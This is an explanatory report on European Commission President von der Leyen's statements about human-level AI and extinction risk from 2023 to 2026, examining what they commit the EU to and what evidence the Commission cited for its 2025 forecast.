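# European Commission statements on human-level AI and the AI Act's systemic-risk category

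## Who speaks for the Commission, and what would count as planning for human-level AI?

The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union (EU). Its President, Ursula von der Leyen, has made three notable statements about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. In September 2023 she quoted a warning about human extinction from AI. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". In September 2026 she called for a slower pace on models that help build their own successors. During the same period the EU adopted the AI Act, which puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those "with systemic risk".

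These statements alone don't show that the EU is preparing for machines as capable as people, though it may be. A Commission President can say things that bind nobody, and a government can worry about an event, or even predict it, without planning for it.

### What the President can decide

The Commission alone may propose new EU laws, according to the European Union's *European Commission*, an official introduction to the institution. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, are responsible for passing them. The Commission also manages EU spending and, together with the EU's Court of Justice, makes sure that member states apply EU law. It supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models directly, through its AI Office.

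The College of 27 Commissioners, one from each member state, leads the Commission. The President is one of the 27. National leaders, meeting as the European Council (a different body from the Council of the EU), propose a candidate for President, who then needs the votes of a majority of the members of Parliament. The President sets the Commission's policy direction and assigns the portfolios. *The 2026 State of the Union address* (Baraník, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that commentators speak of a growing "presidentialisation" of the Commission, meaning that the President is now more than the "first among equals".

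Decisions still belong to the College. Its 27 members usually decide by consensus. If they vote, a simple majority is enough, and the President's vote counts the same as any other member's. A draft law becomes an official Commission proposal only when the College adopts it. So when von der Leyen says "we expect", she speaks with the authority of her office, but she is not stating a College decision unless the College has made one.

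### Speeches, communications and regulations

Speeches have no legal force, but some have a regular route into policy. The main one is the State of the Union address, which the President gives to Parliament each September. It rests on a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission, which they replaced with a new one in 2026, and is not required by the EU Treaties. Parliament debates the address, and about a month later the Commission presents its work programme, which lists what it intends to propose the following year. There is also a letter of intent. The European Commission's *What is the State of the Union?* (2025) records that von der Leyen sent the 2025 letter, which set out the laws and other initiatives the Commission had in mind, to the President of Parliament and the Prime Minister of Denmark, which then held the Council's rotating presidency.

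The 2026 address called for a slower pace in frontier AI, but the measures that went with it don't oblige any company to slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying that the chief executives of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". The call made headlines, including Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The European Commission's official summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists a meeting with the main AI laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier", more work with partner countries on evaluating and verifying models, and a set of initiatives to get AI into sectors such as health and transport.

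Von der Leyen gave the May 2025 speech outside that yearly cycle, at an annual conference on the EU budget. A conference speech does not come with a letter of intent or a parliamentary debate.

A communication, one step up from a speech, is a document in which the Commission sets out its views or intentions to the other institutions. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the EU's legal instruments, and communications are not among them. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains that they grew out of practice. Reference works disagree about what a communication may contain. Gaois' *communication from the Commission*, an entry in an Irish terminology collection, says that it sets out new programmes and policies and has "no legal significance". EU Monitor's *Communication* says that it never contains policy proposals and at most sketches the direction of future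 policy in broad terms. The disagreement matters little here, because on either account a communication does not bind anyone outside the Commission.

The European Court of Justice enforced that limit in *Case C-57/95* (1997), when it annulled a 1994 Commission communication on pension funds. The Commission had presented the communication as only explaining what the Treaty already required, but the Court found that it created new obligations for the member states, which the Commission had no competence to impose.

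A communication can, however, constrain the Commission to some degree. In one case, the Commission had described in a communication how it would handle complaints about breaches of EU law, but later argued that it had no legal duty to follow that procedure. The European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called this "at least inconsistent, if not unfair" in *1786/2011/(GRK)MHZ* (2013). Because the College normally adopts communications, they are also better evidence of the Commission's collective view than the President's speeches.

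A regulation, by contrast, binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without needing a national law. The AI Act is a regulation, which the Commission proposed and Parliament and the Council amended and passed, and a company that breaks it can face a fine. As EU law allows, the two legislators also gave the Commission a limited power to supplement or amend the Act's "non-essential elements" by itself, so the Commission's beliefs about AI still matter after the Act has passed.

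### The seven-year budget

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time in the multiannual financial framework, which limits how much each annual budget can spend in each area. The Council adopts the framework unanimously after Parliament consents. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027 and totals about €1.2 trillion.

The EU's seven-year budget leaves little money for unforeseen needs. In May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* that 90% of the money was allocated from the start and that less than 4% was flexible. On a budget of €1.2 trillion, that is under €48 billion over seven years. Negotiators drew up the plan in 2019 and 2020, before the pandemic ended and about two years before ChatGPT was released.

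In July 2025 the College adopted its proposal for the next framework, which is to run from 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen put it at €2 trillion in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. According to Baraník, Parliament, the Council and the Commission had still not agreed on it in September 2026. Officials drafting it in 2025 were proposing what the EU could spend in 2034, so they had to take some view of the world nine years ahead, even if only that nobody can know what it will be like. That makes the budget a natural place to look for hidden assumptions about AI.

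### AGI, human-level AI and "human reasoning"

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. "Human-level AI" means the same, except where a source defines it otherwise. There is no agreed test for either. Researchers and companies disagree about which tasks count, whether to compare a system with an average person or an expert, and how much help the system may have. A claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

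"Approach human reasoning" is looser still. Reasoning is only part of what people do with their minds. A program that proved theorems as well as a good mathematician would have come close to human reasoning in one field, but it would not be AGI if it couldn't learn an unfamiliar office job over three months, remember what the boss said in the first week and notice when the instructions had stopped making sense. "Approach" is also vague. A system can approach a level for years without reaching it, and someone who says that AI will "approach" human reasoning has not said how close it must get.

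The two phrases are easily confused. A post on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who follow AI risk, quoted the 2025 speech correctly, but its title, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, dropped "approach" and turned "reasoning" into a general level of ability. One reader replied that the sentence was best read as a sign that von der Leyen had moved towards shorter timelines on the advice of experts, and that she wasn't really trying to make a prediction. That may be right, but she did give a date, which people don't usually do when they are only signalling a change of outlook.

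### Forecast, scenario, precaution, planning assumption

Arguments about whether a government "expects" something mix up four things. They are easier to tell apart in an example that no one has strong feelings about, such as a town on a river.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain date. If a town's hydrologist says the river will top the quay by Thursday night, everyone will know by Friday morning whether she was right.

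A scenario describes something that might happen. For example, a town's engineers might map the streets that would flood if the river rose by three metres. They aren't claiming that it will, so a dry year wouldn't prove the map wrong.

A precaution is something one does in case an event happens. A town council can be right to buy sandbags even if it thinks a flood is quite unlikely. If a flood would do €10 million of damage and the chance of one in any year is one in fifty, protection that prevented all the damage would be worth up to €200,000 a year.

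A planning assumption is a proposition that an organisation treats as true when it sets rules, budgets or timetables. For example, a council might lease out riverside allotments only until 2040 because its maps show them under water by then. The council is planning on the assumption that the plots will flood, even if the councillors are not certain of this and never state it.

Real speeches tend to combine these. Shortly after the sentence about AI, von der Leyen turned to storms, floods and heatwaves. She said no one could predict where or when the next one would hit, only that they would become more frequent, and she wanted a budget that could respond like "an emergency strike force". She was using a forecast about how often disasters will come to support a precaution against disasters whose dates nobody knows. She used the dated forecast about AI to support the same request for a more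 flexible budget. The speech doesn't show whether the Commission then wrote any rule or set any sum as if the AI forecast were true.

### Four tests for an implicit assumption

An organisation rarely identifies its assumptions, so readers have to infer them from what it has decided. Four questions, written for this reference, help with this. No EU institution uses them, and they have no legal standing.

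1. Does the text name the event? Here that means AGI, human-level AI or some clear equivalent. In an EU regulation it matters where the name stands. The recitals at the front give the legislators' reasons and do not bind anyone by themselves, while the articles do.
2. Does any trigger depend on it? A trigger is the condition that switches on a duty or a payment, as when a town must open its shelters once the river passes five metres.
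3. Would the rule, sum or timetable be different without it? The fair comparison is with a drafter who thinks the event possible but doesn't count on it. Compare with someone who thinks it impossible, and every sandbag turns into an assumption.
4. Would the measure lose its point if the event never came? Fire insurance does not lose its point because the house never burns. A lease that ends early to make way for the river does, if the river stays where it is.

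The shelter rule is a precaution against a flood, while the allotment leases assume the river will rise. The shelter rule names the flood and has a trigger that depends on it, but a council that thought a flood merely possible would have written the same rule, and the rule would still make sense after thirty dry years. The leases may never mention water, so a text search could miss the assumption, and they end on a calendar date whatever the river does. But a council that wasn't expecting the river to rise would have let the plots for longer, and the end date serves no purpose if the river stays low.

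So the last two questions matter more than the first two, but they are much harder to answer. Searching a law for a phrase is easy, but showing what its drafters would otherwise have done takes evidence such as earlier drafts, impact assessments or the drafters' own account of why they chose a number. Where that evidence is missing, nobody has shown that the drafters were acting on an assumption.

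No instrument can measure AGI the way a gauge measures the height of a river. Legislators who had AGI in mind might well avoid the word and use a stand-in that an official can check, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act contains such a figure. The Act's silence about AGI therefore doesn't settle whether legislators had it in mind. The figure doesn't settle it either, since one can want to regulate powerful models for reasons unrelated to human-level AI.

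### Main dates

- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- September 2023: von der Leyen quotes the statement in her State of the Union address.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- May 2025: von der Leyen says that AI should approach human reasoning "already next year".
- July 2025: a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models appears, and the Commission proposes the 2028–2034 budget.
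- November 2025: scientists ask von der Leyen in an open letter to withdraw the claim about human reasoning.
- August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- September 2026: von der Leyen calls for a slower pace on self-improving models.

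## Why did von der Leyen quote the extinction statement in 2023?

In September 2023, von der Leyen read the European Parliament a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. She used it to argue for rules, an international panel of experts and opening Europe's supercomputers to start-ups. Three days earlier, she had made much the same case without mentioning extinction.

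### The statement of 30 May 2023

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains why the statement is only one sentence long. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and the Center wanted to show how many of them shared that concern. A single sentence could also attract signatories who disagreed about most other things.

More than 350 people had signed the statement when IT Brew published *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Neither did Meta's leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).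 Kersti Kaljulaid, a former President of Estonia, was among the European signatories.

The statement gives no date or probability, and it doesn't mention AGI, describe how AI might cause extinction or propose a policy. People who put the risk at 1% over a century or at 50% within ten years could both sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war fits this vagueness, since governments prepare for both without claiming to know when either will come. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote only that the technology "might one day" threaten humanity.

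Two months before the May statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large-scale AI development. The companies ignored it, as the institute admits in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*. The May statement did not call for a halt to any work, which made it easier for a chief executive to sign and for a politician to quote.

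### The AI passage of the address

Von der Leyen (2023) spent a few minutes on AI in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, a long speech that also covered farming, migration, Ukraine and EU enlargement. She introduced the topic by discussing the internet, which had spread knowledge but also disinformation and harmful content. She said Europe had led the world in managing those risks and should do the same for AI. AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and help address climate change, she said, but "we also should not underestimate the very real threats". She then said that hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts had recently issued a warning, and read out their statement word for word.

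After the quotation, she called AI a general technology with civilian and military uses and said it was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated". She argued that this left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly, so Europe and its partners should lead work on a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

Von der Leyen meant mainly the AI Act when she spoke of guardrails. Parliament and the Council were then negotiating the Act, and she asked them to adopt it as soon as possible. She said the Commission's "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way.

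On governance, von der Leyen proposed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on it and study AI's benefits as well as its risks.

For the third pillar, she announced that the EU would open its high-performance computers to AI start-ups to train their models. She also noted that seven large technology companies in the United States had agreed to voluntary safety rules, and said that the Commission would ask AI companies to commit to the principles of the AI Act before it came into force.

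The plan to help more companies train models had little to do with the extinction warning, and would have puzzled a listener who expected a proposal on dangerous models. It didn't contradict the warning, since a start-up with some hours on a public supercomputer is unlikely to build the world's most powerful model.

### What the quotation committed her to

Von der Leyen endorsed the statement to some extent by reading it out straight after the words "very real threats". She would not have put it there if she had thought the warning absurd, so it is fair to say that in 2023 she treated extinction from AI as a risk that governments should take seriously.

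Von der Leyen was arguing for a precaution, in the terms of the first section, and it would be unfair to say that she predicted extinction or human-level AI. Like the signatories, she gave no date or probability, and she didn't mention human-level AI. The statement doesn't depend on human-level AI either, since a system well short of that level might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Her remark that AI had outpaced its developers' expectations was about the past. It suggested that more surprises were coming, but not which ones or when.

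Her programme also left out the signatories' only request, that reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority. Her own "number one priority" was human-centric AI, a phrase the Commission had used for years.

The best evidence of why von der Leyen quoted the statement is her speech at the G20 summit on 10 September. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023), she told the other leaders that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were calling for regulation. She asked for a new global framework against "systemic societal risks" and for a body similar to the IPCC, but did not mention extinction.

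Von der Leyen's case for a global framework and an expert panel didn't depend on the extinction statement, because she had already made that case at the G20. The AI Act didn't depend on it either, since the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. In Strasbourg she used the statement as she had used the makers' plea for regulation three days before, to argue that governments should act because the people who know the technology best are worried. The statement made that argument more alarming, and she had a reason to want that, because the next round of negotiations on the AI Act was less than three weeks away and European elections were due in under 300 days. This is an inference from the two texts and the calendar, and she may have had other reasons.

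Seven weeks after the address, on 2 November, von der Leyen told the British government's summit, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*). She added that some people said five years and some disagreed. Eighteen months later, she gave a specific year herself.

The prepared text of von der Leyen's Bletchley remarks doesn't mention extinction, although the meeting was about the safety of the most advanced models. She drew lessons from nuclear energy, aviation and cybersecurity. She argued that the history of the atomic bomb showed the need for independent scientists who are free to call out risks, and that flying had become safe because the industry reports and investigates every error. She also said that since nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, developers must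 act fast when something goes wrong, including after a model is on the market. Her general principle was that a company's responsibility should grow with its model's capability and risks. A government can apply that principle without taking a view on when machines will reason, because it only has to compare existing models.

### Who welcomed it, and who objected

The quotation drew little response in the chamber. According to the verbatim record (European Parliament, 2023), none of the first three group leaders to reply, Manfred Weber, Iratxe García Pérez and Stéphane Séjourné, mentioned it. Weber mentioned AI once, along with cancer research, as a field in which Europe should bring its best minds together.

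Journalists were more interested in the practical proposals. The AFP news agency's report, published in The Peninsula as *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* (2023), led with the panel. The Italian agency ANSA also led with the panel and mentioned the extinction warning further down. Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, in the Brussels news service Agence Europe, began with the supercomputers and did not mention extinction.

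People worried about catastrophic risk noticed the speech. The Future of Life Institute wrote that day that it "notably referred to extinction risk" and took this as a sign of growing urgency among lawmakers. The advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety counted the speech as part of a "profound shift" in AI policy within six months, but thought none of the legislative proposals then under consideration would prevent or delay superintelligent AI. That criticism also fits what von der Leyen asked for in 2023, since she did not ask any company to slow down, though she did in 2026.

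The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani was harsher. In *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post to an Italian mailing list, she reproduced the passage under a single line calling it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Parts of the speech fit the charge. Von der Leyen relied on a statement signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, and she wanted technology companies on the expert panel. But she also urged Parliament to move quickly on a binding law governing their products, which fits the charge less well. Tafani could reply that the industry was asking for regulation, as von der Leyen had said at the G20. Judging whether the law then suited the companies requires looking at the law itself rather than one speech.

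Nicolas Kayser-Bril made the charge at greater length in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which examines the social effects of automated systems. He begins with the tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by talking up future catastrophes, so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems look small and only the companies seem able to control their creations. He points out that a Commission document of 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. He writes that by September 2023 von der Leyen was repeating the industry's framing, and that "a few seconds later" she praised voluntary rules.

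Kayser-Bril is right that the vocabulary had changed, but the rest of his case is weaker. He attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were signatories, as were many academics with no AI company to protect. Von der Leyen praised voluntary rules about 370 words after the quotation, and in between she called for the AI Act to be adopted quickly. At Bletchley she said that public authorities needed binding rules and powers of intervention as a backstop to self-regulation. Kayser-Bril also says that she pushed to water down much of the Act a few months later, but he doesn't say which changes he means. The Act that passed in 2024 included duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

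Other critics were more concerned about distraction than motives. Matt O'Shaughnessy, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), argued that hype about superintelligence "could lead policy astray" by diverting attention and resources from more pressing problems. The Center for AI Safety had already addressed this objection in its press release, in which its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments should confront the risk to human existence while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* added that different risks often share solutions.

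The critics have a point about the speech itself, because extinction is the only threat from AI that the passage names. Von der Leyen said nothing there about software that discriminates against job applicants or about faked videos, and when she mentioned disinformation, she was describing the internet. The objection is less convincing on policy, because the first thing she asked for was the AI Act, and most of the Commission's draft concerned present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

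The two camps also disagree less than their quarrels suggest. AlgorithmWatch says in its position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to letting AGI crowd out everything else. The Future of Life Institute warned the organisers of the Bletchley summit against looking only at existential threats or only at current events.

The technology writer Jürgen Geuter questioned the signatories' sincerity. In a post that appears in The European Conservative's *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”*, he wrote that if they were serious, they would stop building these systems and selling access to them. This is a reasonable challenge to a chief executive, though the executive may believe that rivals would carry on regardless. It doesn't apply to professors who don't sell AI systems. An insincere signatory can also be right about the risk, so a government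 has to judge the warning on other grounds.

### What came of the proposals

Von der Leyen got her law: the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

The idea of an expert panel was not von der Leyen's own, as Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #128* (2023) pointed out within days. The French President, Emmanuel Macron, had announced an "IPCC" for AI in 2018, but governments set up a looser forum instead, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. By the Bletchley summit, von der Leyen had moved on as well. She described the IPCC model as what she had had in mind "at that time" and proposed four other things: independent scientists with public money and computing power, international standards for safety tests, compulsory reporting of significant incidents, and a system of alerts. Only in August 2025 did the UN General Assembly create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI,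 which is close to what she had described in Strasbourg.

Von der Leyen also hoped for a global framework with the AI Act as its blueprint, but Digital Watch thought this looked premature even then. The Act was not yet law, and Japan, which chaired the G7 group of rich democracies that year, preferred non-binding guidelines. The voluntary commitments went ahead as the AI Pact, which the Internal Market Commissioner, Thierry Breton, was already promoting to large technology companies.

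At Bletchley, von der Leyen also outlined a European AI Office to oversee the most advanced models, which she had not mentioned in her September address. The Commission established the office in February 2024.

The supercomputer pledge progressed fastest. By November 2023, according to von der Leyen, start-ups already had access to two machines, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. In January 2024 the Commission adopted a package for AI start-ups that it expected to generate close to €4 billion of public and private investment by 2027. The largest part, €2.1 billion from the Commission and member states, was for "AI factories", meaning new or upgraded supercomputers and related services.

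The European Commission mentioned the package in its 2024 reply to the European Court of Auditors, which had examined the EU's investment in AI. The Commission described the 2023 address as the speech in which the President stressed "the importance of rising to the moment" and of making use of Europe's supercomputers, but left out the warning about extinction. Because the audit was about investment, the omission is weak evidence of how seriously the Commission took the risk.

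## What did von der Leyen say in May 2025, and on what evidence?

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen told the Annual EU Budget Conference that during the talks on the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on: "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her September 2023 warning about extinction had not said when it might happen.

The first sentence describes what people believed in 2019 and 2020, and the second forecasts an event in 2026. She gave no source for either, as is usual for speakers at a budget conference. The Commission did not name its sources until about three months after a civil-liberties group asked for them.

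### An example of unpredictability, with a date

Von der Leyen was listing the lessons of the current budget, the first of which was that the next budget had to be more flexible. She called the current budget's flexibility, under 4% of the total, "far too small and too fragmented". She argued that the EU needed more room "because we simply do not know what we will be facing next". Her first example was AI and her second was natural disasters. Straight after the forecast, she said it was "simply impossible" to tell today where innovation would have taken Europe by 2034, when the next budget ends.

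The example fits her argument badly, because she predicted a technological development while arguing that nobody can foresee technology. If the old date was wrong by 24 years, a listener who accepted her argument had good reason to distrust the new date too.

The new date, 2026, falls within the current budget framework, while the one she was arguing for starts in 2028. If the Commission had been sure of its forecast, officials could have planned the new budget knowing that AI close to human reasoning would already have arrived. Uncertainty about what would happen afterwards was the better reason for flexibility, and she gave that reason in the next sentence.

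A more charitable reading would make the passage consistent. Von der Leyen may have meant that the size of the revision, from 2050 to 2026 in about five years, shows that AI is unpredictable, and that the new date is just the latest estimate, which might soon change again. But people who expect to revise an estimate don't usually introduce it with "we expect", and she could have made the same point by saying that the negotiators of 2020 had not foreseen ChatGPT.

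The forecast drew little attention on the day. The Reuters report *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues* (Strupczewski, 2025) quoted both sentences without comment. It was mainly about farm subsidies, regional funds and who would repay the EU's pandemic debt.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had already mentioned this forecast fourteen weeks earlier, on 11 February, when she told an audience in Paris: "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Both texts use the phrase "approach human reasoning", so a speechwriter probably carried it over from the first to the second.

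The May 2025 forecast was only slightly more cautious than the February one. "Within a year" from February 2025 means by February 2026, while "next year" allows until the end of December 2026, about ten months later.

The larger change was from "some expect" in February 2025 to "we expect" in May, which turned a report of other people's opinions into von der Leyen's own forecast. That forecast could turn out wrong, while the February statement was true however AI developed. In May she also left out the disagreement she had acknowledged at Bletchley in November 2023, when she said that she did not know how close machines were to reasoning and that people's estimates differed.

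In Paris, as later at the budget conference, von der Leyen's argument depended little on the forecast. She used it to show how fast the field was moving, and added that three generations of more powerful models had appeared in little over a year. She then described Europe's strategy of getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services and lending supercomputers to start-ups. "The AI race is far from over," she said, and "we are only at the beginning." This wording may suggest that she was not convinced machines would be close to human reasoning within twelve months.

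The AI Continent Action Plan, a communication of April 2025, is the closest thing to a collective Commission view from those months. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes its forecast that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". This gives "we expect" some backing, since the Commission had written that it expected a large advance. But a leap towards AGI could still fall far short of it, and the quoted passage doesn't mention 2026.

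### Did "we" think 2050?

It is unclear whom von der Leyen meant by "we". The Commission proposed the 2021–2027 budget in May 2018, when Jean-Claude Juncker was its President and von der Leyen was Germany's defence minister. She became President in December 2019 and held the post during the last year of negotiations. "We" could mean the Commission under both Presidents, the EU institutions in general, or people who thought about AI at the time.

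If it meant the Commission, readers might expect a document that gives the date. Von der Leyen named no such document, and neither of the two fullest press accounts of the later disclosure mentions one.

Some EU papers of the period did discuss machines with general abilities. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside specialists the Commission had appointed, published a short paper defining AI. The group described general AI as a system able to perform most activities that humans can, and said that all AI then in use was narrow, meaning built for one task or a few. It listed common-sense reasoning among the unsolved problems but gave no date for solving them. The paper was independent advice and did not commit the Commission.

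The European Parliament came closer to giving a date in a 2016 draft of its resolution on robotics, which said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". The version that Parliament adopted in February 2017 said "in the long-term" instead. Both texts spoke of a possibility, and neither mentioned 2050, though a few decades from 2016 could easily end there.

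The 2050 date summarizes what AI researchers believed quite well. The two surveys usually cited at the time asked different questions.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 responses. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most-cited authors alone, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

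In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), set a higher standard, requiring that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025).

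The year 2050 is almost halfway between 2040 and 2061, so an official who looked up the experts' view in 2019 and rounded it could well have arrived at that figure. But if von der Leyen's sentence was based on these surveys, it left out three details.

Both surveys' questions were about work, not reasoning, and the wording mattered a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50% date was more than a century away. The questions were also about when machines would reach a level, and they would have to approach it earlier. A 50% date is the date by which respondents thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. People who gave it a one-in-ten chance by 2022 or 2025 did not think that it would "only" happen around 2050.

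This matters more for the second half of her claim than for the first. By the time she spoke in May 2025, Grace and colleagues had repeated their survey with 2,778 researchers. They conducted it in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The new forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

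The same kind of source therefore gives roughly 2050 for the earlier period and roughly 2047 for the later one. The date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance had moved 14 years earlier since 2016, with nearly all of that change in a single year, but it was still nowhere near 2026. The drop from 2050 to "next year" looks so large partly because the two dates seem to come from different kinds of people. The first seems to come from something like a survey of researchers and the second, as the disclosure later suggested, largely from the heads of AI companies, some of whom were already giving early dates in 2019. A fair comparison would have used surveys for both dates, or executives for both.

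### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation in Dublin, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The most detailed account of the answer is *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an article in the Italian online newspaper L'Indipendente. After about three months, the Commission replied that its estimates rested on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It cited Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who had signed the extinction statement, and three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

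The three months may not have been unusual. The EU's rules on access to documents give an institution 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15, and the same again if the applicant asks it to reconsider, for a total of twelve weeks. The scientists who later wrote to von der Leyen still called it "a lengthy process" in their letter, which is excerpted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025).

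Those rules cover existing documents and don't oblige an institution to explain itself or write anything new. A request like the ICCL's could therefore have produced a briefing note from before 20 May that contained the forecast and a reference for it. L'Indipendente mentions no such note. The answer it describes reads more like an explanation that officials put together for the applicant. The Commission supplied sources and quotations, according to Combs's article in the Emirati newspaper The National, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. Such an answer shows what the Commission was prepared to cite when asked, but it is weaker evidence of what the speechwriter had read.

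Bengio's name soon fell out of the story. The scientists' letter says that von der Leyen relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and Combs, who follows the ICCL's account, names the same three. Only L'Indipendente has all four, and it adds, fairly, that three of them run companies with an obvious financial interest in high expectations. The omission makes the Commission look worse than it should. Bengio is a university professor who has spent years warning about the technology, and nobody could call his forecasts sales talk. (The same article in The National describes her statement as one about "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Her speech doesn't contain the word.)

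Including Bengio helps the Commission's reputation more than it supports the forecast, though, because that support depends on whether any of the four had said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

### What the four had said by May 2025

The press accounts don't reproduce the quotations that the Commission sent, but all four men had made their expectations public.

Amodei comes closest. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer, and work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each working faster than a human. He thought this could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. On the day of von der Leyen's Paris speech, he published a statement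 about the same summit, giving 2026 or 2027 as possible and 2030 as almost certainly the latest.

Amodei gave 2026 as the early end of a range. Von der Leyen presented it as the expected date ("we expect"), but for a much weaker capability than he described. A machine could approach human reasoning long before it outdid Nobel laureates in most fields, so someone who believes machines might outdo the laureates in 2026 or 2027 can reasonably expect them to approach human reasoning by 2026. This is the best case for her sentence, and it depends entirely on how far Amodei's judgement can be trusted.

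In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI as the company had traditionally understood it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The post's only dated forecast was a much smaller claim, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. In a Bloomberg interview that month, he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, so his forecast was consistent with AGI in 2026 but did not predict it.

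Huang supports the claim least. At a Stanford University event in March 2024, he was asked how long it would take to build computers that think like people. He said it depended on the definition. If the goal was to pass any test that people could set, he guessed five years, or 2029. By other definitions it might take much longer, he said, because scientists still disagreed about how the human mind works and engineers need a defined target. He, too, was talking about reaching a level and not approaching it, so his answer doesn't contradict an earlier date for the weaker claim, but it doesn't support "next year" on its own.

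Bengio's position had changed in the direction von der Leyen described. He told a United States Senate committee in July 2023 that researchers who used to place human-level AI decades or even centuries away now thought it might come within a few years or decades. His testimony supports her general claim that the expected date had moved closer, but it doesn't support a single year.

Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which some 30 governments backed and to which the EU named a representative. The report concluded that the capabilities of general-purpose AI might advance slowly, extremely rapidly or at any pace in between over the coming months and years. It was the source to cite if von der Leyen wanted to show a budget conference that nobody can tell where AI is going, because it was recent, dozens of independent experts had worked on it, and it reached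 the conclusion she was about to draw.

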